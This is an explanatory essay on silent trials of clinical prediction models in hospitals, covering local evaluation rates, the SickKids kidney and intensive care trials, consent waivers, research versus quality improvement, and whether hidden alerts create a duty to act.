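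US hospitals already check their predictive models unevenly. *Moving beyond the benchmarks*, a 2026 paper on evaluating healthcare AI, cites a survey using 2023 data in which 61% of US hospitals with predictive models evaluated accuracy locally and 44% assessed bias. The Association of Health Care Journalists' *Hospitals don’t always test AI for accuracy and bias, study says* (2025) reports that Nong, who led the survey, and her team found local evaluation more common at hospitals that had high operating margins, belonged to larger health systems or had built their own models. Most hospitals got predictive tools from the company that supplies their electronic records.

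Later figures look better. In 2024, 71% of hospitals used predictive AI within their electronic records, up from 66% a year earlier, according to a brief from the US health department's technology office, ASTP (2025). Healthcare Dive reports from the same brief that 82% of these hospitals had evaluated accuracy and 74% had checked for bias. The hospitals reported this themselves, and an "evaluation" could be anything from a silent trial to a look at the vendor's figures. Only half of critical access hospitals, which are small and mostly remote, used predictive AI, compared with 80% of other hospitals.

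Requiring the full translational trial everywhere would probably widen that difference. Small hospitals would go without useful tools, or produce paperwork that satisfied the rule but tested little. Exempting them would be worse for their patients, who may differ most from the people in the training data. A mandate also would not remove the practical obstacles described in the July 2026 review, which cites an evaluation of chest-imaging AI in England's National Health Service. The evaluation found that staffing, contracts, incompatible systems and a lack of project managers held hospitals back.

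Hospitals can divide the work, however. Some faults, such as the kidney model flagging everyone, can be found with very few cases. A small hospital can also check within weeks whether data arrive on time, how many alerts the model would raise and whether any group of patients gets no scores. Estimating sensitivity for girls, or for a minority language group, takes far more cases, so similar hospitals would have to pool their results under one protocol. Pooling can hide a fault at one site in the average, but an estimate from six local cases would provide little information about that site anyway.

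Shared guidance would also reduce the work of designing each trial from scratch. In October 2026 T-CAIREM, a University of Toronto centre for AI in medicine, released a free framework for governing hospital AI from purchase to retirement, with input from all 15 members of the city's academic hospital network. Muhammad Mamdani, its director and a co-author of the framework, also signed the CANAIRI paper. CANAIRI's own guidance would have to go further and specify a version of the silent trial small enough for a hospital without a research department. Until it does, there would be no agreed standard to enforce if trials became mandatory. McCradden described mandatory trials as an ultimate goal but has not specified who would enforce them.

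## The ethics of running a model silently on patients

If silent trials became mandatory, hospitals would have to run untested software on patients, most of whom had not agreed to it. In their 2022 research ethics framework, McCradden and colleagues set out an ethical justification for each stage of the SickKids pathway. The case for the silent stage comes down to four claims:

1. A model that nobody has tested on current patients may harm them if clinicians act on it.
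2. A silent trial can find many of the model's faults at minimal risk, because nobody acts on the output.
3. The results help to establish clinical equipoise, which a trial that affects care needs. Equipoise is real uncertainty among experts about which of two options is better for patients.
4. The work therefore belongs under research ethics review, which can adapt to it.

The kidney model supports the first two claims. If clinicians had relied on the original version in August 2020, it would have wrongly marked 387 healthy or self-resolving kidneys for surgery. Kwong and colleagues write that the silent trial exposed the failure without harming anyone through misclassification, and that researchers have an "ethical obligation" to test such tools in a minimal-risk setting first. A clinic would probably have noticed within days that the tool flagged every child, but it might have spent years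 using a model that failed only in girls.

A silent trial can rule a clinical trial out as well as justify one, because it can show whether there is equipoise, the uncertainty among experts that makes a randomised trial ethical. The kidney model's AUROC of 0.90 on past records might have persuaded experts that it was worth a randomised trial. But in the first silent trial it flagged everyone, so no informed expert could have been uncertain whether it would help, and a randomised trial would have been unethical. Experts could be uncertain again once the repaired model reached 0.91 on new patients, because an accurate prediction may or may not improve care.

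Equipoise is a disputed standard. *What do we talk about when we talk about "equipoise"?*, an interview study, ends by raising the possibility that a different framework should replace it. Silent trials would probably still be justified under a new framework, since any sensible one would require some reason to expect a benefit before a tool affects patients.

In JustEFAB, McCradden, Odusi and colleagues add that skipping the silent trial wastes research. The planned clinical study of the kidney model needs 322 children. If it had used the original version of the model, every clinician in the study would have received the same useless prediction, which would have wasted the families' time and the hospital's money.

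None of this shows that an ethics board has to be in charge. In *Research Ethics Broadly Writ* (2011), James Anderson, the framework's second author, and colleagues including Sawatzky-Girling criticised governments, sponsors and researchers for treating research ethics as nothing more than board review.

### Research or quality improvement

Hospitals routinely check their own services without asking an ethics board. US federal rules define research as a systematic investigation designed to contribute to generalizable knowledge. A hospital that runs a purchased sepsis model silently for three months, only to decide whether to switch on the alerts, could reasonably call this quality improvement. If it plans to publish the results for other hospitals, the same work looks like research, even though patients face the same risks and cannot tell the difference.

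Whether a silent trial is classed as research or quality improvement mainly affects who checks the plan. An ethics board reviews research protocols beforehand and decides whether patients must consent, while hospital managers may be the only people who review a quality improvement plan. *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research* treats the silent stage as research. In the United States, according to the guide, it typically qualifies for expedited review, a quicker procedure for low-risk studies. The board still has to decide whether the software is a medical device, which would bring further oversight, and the team has to assess bias across groups of patients.

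By contrast, *Development and Integration of Machine Learning Algorithm to Identify Peripheral Arterial Disease*, an interview study about introducing an algorithm that finds narrowed arteries, did not go to the board because it met the institution's definition of quality improvement. It was not a silent trial, but it shows that whether a project goes to the board can depend on the institution's own definition.

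One way around the problem is to give patients the same protections under either label. *Accommodating quality and service improvement research within existing ethical principles* lists seven obligations that Faden and colleagues proposed for health systems that learn from routine care, including respecting patients' rights, sparing them non-clinical risks and burdens, addressing health inequalities and continually learning how to improve care. On this view, a hospital that adopts AI owes its patients something like a silent trial, and a review process so slow that nobody runs one is also an ethical problem.

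But a hospital keen to launch a tool could use the quality improvement label to avoid outside scrutiny. A reasonable compromise would be a short board review based on a standard protocol, with a full review if staff on the ward can see live scores or data leave the hospital.

In *Should the Use of Adaptive Machine Learning Systems in Medicine be Classified as Research?*, Sparrow, Hatherley and colleagues ask whether even the ordinary clinical use of models that keep learning after launch is research. A silent trial of such a model tests only the version running at the time.

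### Consent, notice and privacy

The Common Rule, the US regulation for federally funded research on people, allows a review board to waive consent. Rahimzadeh, Jaffe and Spector-Bagdady explain in *Data Procurement and Consent* that, among other conditions, the study must involve no more than minimal risk and must not be practicable without the waiver. Under guidance from Queen's University in Canada, researchers should likewise get consent before they start unless the research ethics board has approved an exception.

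SickKids applied similar tests to a silent trial in its 42-bed intensive care unit. *How to validate Machine Learning Models Prior to Deployment* (Tonekaboni, Morgenshtern and colleagues, 2022) describes the protocol, which McCradden co-wrote. Every minute, the model uses the last ten minutes of signals from the bedside monitors to estimate a child's risk of deteriorating. The team planned to run it for six months on up to 1,200 children. The board waived consent because the trial did not alter standard care, which made the risk minimal, and because the unit lacked the research staff to ask every family.

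The minimal-risk argument is strong as long as the output stays hidden. The staffing argument is weaker, because a hospital could make consent impracticable for any study by not paying for anyone to ask. A better reason to waive consent is that asking for it would distort the results. Families who are frightened, absent or not fluent in English would be less likely to agree, and the team wanted to compare the model's accuracy across age groups and first languages. A trial limited to those who consented might miss the children most at risk of biased predictions.

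Tonekaboni and colleagues also write that "no patients were included" in the silent stage. This wording is strange because the model scores every child in the unit. The children receive no intervention, but the team uses their data and could expose it.

Symons and colleagues (2020) examined trials with minimal risk and found that ethics committees varied in their decisions about waivers, partly because the conditions for granting one are hard to interpret. Two hospitals could therefore submit the same silent trial and get different decisions.

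Patients can be told about a silent trial even when consent is waived. *Protecting Life While Preserving Liberty*, a paper on AI for suicide prevention, argues that health systems must tell patients and clinicians about AI risk models because the models can be wrong, may monitor sensitive data such as psychiatry notes, and may recommend or trigger interventions. In a silent trial nobody acts on the output, which mostly removes the danger of a wrong or unexpected intervention, but the concern about sensitive data still applies.

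Hatherley (2024), in *Are clinicians ethically obligated to disclose their use of medical machine learning*, rejects a general duty of disclosure. He argues that mandatory disclosure could even harm patients by giving those responsible for a badly used system a way to avoid accountability. He is writing about clinicians who use a model in care. In a silent trial they don't use it, so they have even less to disclose at the bedside, but the hospital can still explain what it does with its records.

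At little cost, the hospital could use a poster in the clinic and a page on its website to explain which data the model uses, that it does not affect care, who can see the scores and whom to ask about it. In the kidney clinic's survey, about a third of families did not support using AI in their care, and they might reasonably want to know about the trial. Whether they should also be able to opt out is harder to decide. Letting them opt out would respect their wishes, but if many families in one group opted out, researchers could no longer check whether the model works for that group.

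Silent trials need separate privacy safeguards because hiding a score from doctors doesn't protect the patient data used to produce it. The kidney program ran on a local computer and sent no data out. The intensive care system is more exposed because it links each bed to a patient's record and stores written comments that other evaluators can read. The team should limit and log access to the data and decide in advance when to delete it.

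### When a hidden alert turns out to be right

Suppose a silent trial in intensive care includes 1,200 children, 60 of whom deteriorate. One afternoon the model flags a girl whose doctors think she is stable, and that night she deteriorates.

First, suppose a researcher saw the flag in the afternoon. If the model has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%, it flags 48 of the 60 children who deteriorate and 114 of the 1,140 who don't, so about 30% of flagged children deteriorate. If the model flags the same number at random, only 5% of flagged children deteriorate. A researcher who thought these two possibilities equally likely should have put the girl's risk at about 17%, more than three times the average.

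So an unproven alert can still be weak evidence. It would not justify treating her, since about five out of six such children would be fine without treatment. It might justify a quick look, which staff would do about once a day if they checked every flag. But the model would then be influencing care, which would make its accuracy harder to measure.

*Protecting Life While Preserving Liberty* argues that if AI can predict suicide reliably and validly, its predictions may count as foreseeable risk, which calls for a response ranging from a safety check to a formal assessment. A silent trial tests whether predictions are reliable and valid, so on this view a score creates little obligation to act at the start of the trial and more as good results accumulate.

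Papareddy, Jessurun Lobo and colleagues (2025), in *Transforming sepsis management*, note that withholding actionable alerts complicates equipoise and consent. They cite a 7.6% rise in sepsis mortality for each hour that proper treatment is delayed after blood pressure falls. But their comparison of existing models also shows that alerts can be unreliable. About 27% of alerts from the TREWS system were correct, while the Epic Sepsis Model produced about 109 alerts for each true case. At the start of a silent trial, nobody knows which of these the new model will resemble.

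No settled rules cover the rest, so it is open to argument. A researcher who notices dangerously low oxygen on the girl's monitor should call the ward at once, as a visitor or a cleaner should. The duty comes from the oxygen reading and would exist without the model. If the researcher has only the model's score, the case for calling is much weaker. Researchers should decide in the protocol whether to call, so that the decision doesn't depend on who happens to be looking at the screen.

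This problem arises in the SickKids intensive care protocol. Its evaluators are medical trainees who work in the unit but are not responsible for care while they take part. A trainee goes to the bedside, records their own estimate of the child's risk and only then sees the model's estimate. A trainee who was already worried can raise the alarm based on their own judgment. But one who thought the child was safe until they saw the model's estimate must either stay quiet or let the model influence care. Tonekaboni and colleagues plan to measure how far the model's estimates change the trainees' own, but their published protocol gives no rule for what to do when the model's estimate is alarming.

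A hospital can avoid most of these dilemmas by letting nobody see live scores. The girl then gets the same care as she would without the study, although the hospital has chosen not to know what the model predicts for her. That choice is harder to defend if the hospital keeps the scores hidden long after the model has proved accurate. An independent reviewer could therefore check the results at fixed points and end the silent stage early if the model was clearly good enough for a clinical trial, or clearly hopeless.

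If the researcher reads the flag a week later, it is too late to change the girl's care that night. Hindsight also makes the flag look more reliable than it was, because the team will remember her more easily than the 114 flagged children who stayed well. The team should count her with those children and check her record for warning signs that staff missed. If there were any, the hospital should tell her family, as it would after any other lapse. Otherwise, the flag alone is not evidence of poor care, and the hospital probably has no duty to call the family about it, though it should answer honestly if they ask.

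For slower conditions, a week's delay may still leave time to act. A kidney clinic follows children for months or years, so a high score could change what happens at the next visit. But acting on the original kidney model's flags would have meant acting on all 523, which is a good reason not to make exceptions before a model's accuracy is known.

### The cost of waiting

A silent trial also delays tools that work. Suppose an alert system would save six lives every six months if it works, but cause two deaths through distraction and needless treatment if it doesn't. With even odds, launching it at once would save a net two lives on average in the six months a silent trial would take. A hospital that tested first would lose those two lives, but if the trial reliably identified bad systems, the hospital would then save three lives on average every six months instead of two, and would make up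 the loss after a year of use. If the chance that the system works were below 25%, launching at once would, on average, cause more deaths than it prevented from the start.

These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how the answer depends on how often models fail, how much harm a bad one does, and whether anyone would notice after launch. Waiting is easiest to justify for models with a poor record on new patients. It is hardest to justify for a tool that has already done well in trials at similar hospitals, for which a few weeks of checking local data and alert numbers might be enough.

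Other stages can take longer than the silent one. The vomiting model's trial enrolled patients for about four months. The kidney team submitted the results of both its silent trials within 20 months of starting, but planned to begin its clinical study more than four years after that.

Ethics review also adds time, especially when several hospitals submit the same protocol. Healthy Debate's *Is industry shaping Canada's research ethics ecosystem* (2026) describes initiatives to let a single board approve a study across several jurisdictions, and raises the question of whose interests the changes would serve. One board could approve a shared protocol for silent trials, but each hospital would still need to check how the model performed on its own patients.

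### What ethics boards leave out

Several bioethicists and AI researchers published commentaries alongside the 2022 framework. In *Broadening the Ethical Scope*, Levi, Bernstein and Waeiss (2022) praise much of the silent and clinical stages and welcome equipoise as the moral basis for trials on people. Their main objections concern the earlier stage, when developers obtain data and build the model.

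They point out that US rules require review only for publicly funded research, whereas private companies pay for most development of medical machine learning. Rules for medical devices can also bring private studies under review, so the gap is somewhat narrower than they suggest. McCradden and colleagues rely on data governance to protect patients at this stage, but Levi and colleagues reply that this governance framework is not yet standard practice.

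Silent trials partly answer this objection. A hospital controls its own wards and records, so it can demand a silent trial of any model, whoever paid for it. But by then the developer has already chosen the training data and the outcome to predict. Hospitals also review models one at a time, while a company may sell the same model to hundreds of them, and when one hospital rejects it, the others may not hear. Vayena and Blasimme (2022), in *A Systemic Approach to the Oversight of Machine Learning Clinical Translation*, favour oversight of the system as a whole. A shared register of silent trials, including the failures, would be one step in that direction.

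Levi and colleagues also object that ethics boards consider harm to research participants but not to society. Under the Common Rule, boards should not consider "possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained in the research". A model that predicts which patients will become seriously ill could pass a silent trial with excellent accuracy and no harm to anyone in the study, and an insurer could later use it to refuse coverage. A hospital could also use an accurate model to replace experienced staff with a cheaper system, although the developers meant the model to support those staff.

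This is a serious gap, and more accurate testing would not close it. At Stanford, Levi and colleagues introduced an Ethics and Society Review Board, which a large AI institute uses for its grants. Applicants describe the main risks to society and how they will reduce them. A panel from several disciplines responds, and the institute releases the money only when the process is complete. The review happens before researchers have fixed their data and methods, much earlier than a silent trial. But it depends on the institute controlling the funding, so it would not reach the private developers whom Levi and colleagues worry about most.

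*Ethics of Autonomous AI Clinical Trials*, a 2026 study that sought consensus among experts, gives both sides some support. The experts agreed that many concerns about autonomous medical AI are longstanding problems of clinical research, which fits the view that existing ethics review can adapt. They also wanted researchers to consider effects on health systems as well as patients, which is closer to what Levi and colleagues ask for.

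### How far the comparison with drugs goes

The framework adapts the ethics of clinical research to AI, so it matters how similar testing a model is to clinical research. The philosopher Alex John London, who later co-wrote the CANAIRI paper, argued in 2019 that medicine already relies on treatments nobody fully understands. Doctors can trust a drug with an unknown mechanism because randomised trials show it works, and they could come to trust an opaque model in a similar way.

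Ratti and Zuchowski, in *Can We Test AI Like We Test Drugs*, think comparing medical AI to drugs is useful but doesn't prove that the same testing methods will work for both. Drugs and models may both be opaque, but experience has shown that randomised trials work for drugs despite their opacity, not because of it. Ratti and Zuchowski therefore call the comparison a "generative analogy", meaning that it suggests a research strategy that researchers then have to justify for machine learning. One example of the strategy is a trial that randomly assigned 80,033 women to have their mammograms read either by two people or by one person with AI support. Early results showed similar rates of cancer detection and a much lower workload with AI.

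Drug testing has no equivalent of the silent trial, because a drug acts on the body as soon as a patient takes it. A prediction has no effect until someone responds to it, so a silent trial can involve little risk but cannot replace a clinical trial. Models are also less portable than drugs. A pill contains the same molecule in Toronto and Adelaide, but a change of image format was enough to break the kidney model inside the hospital that built it.
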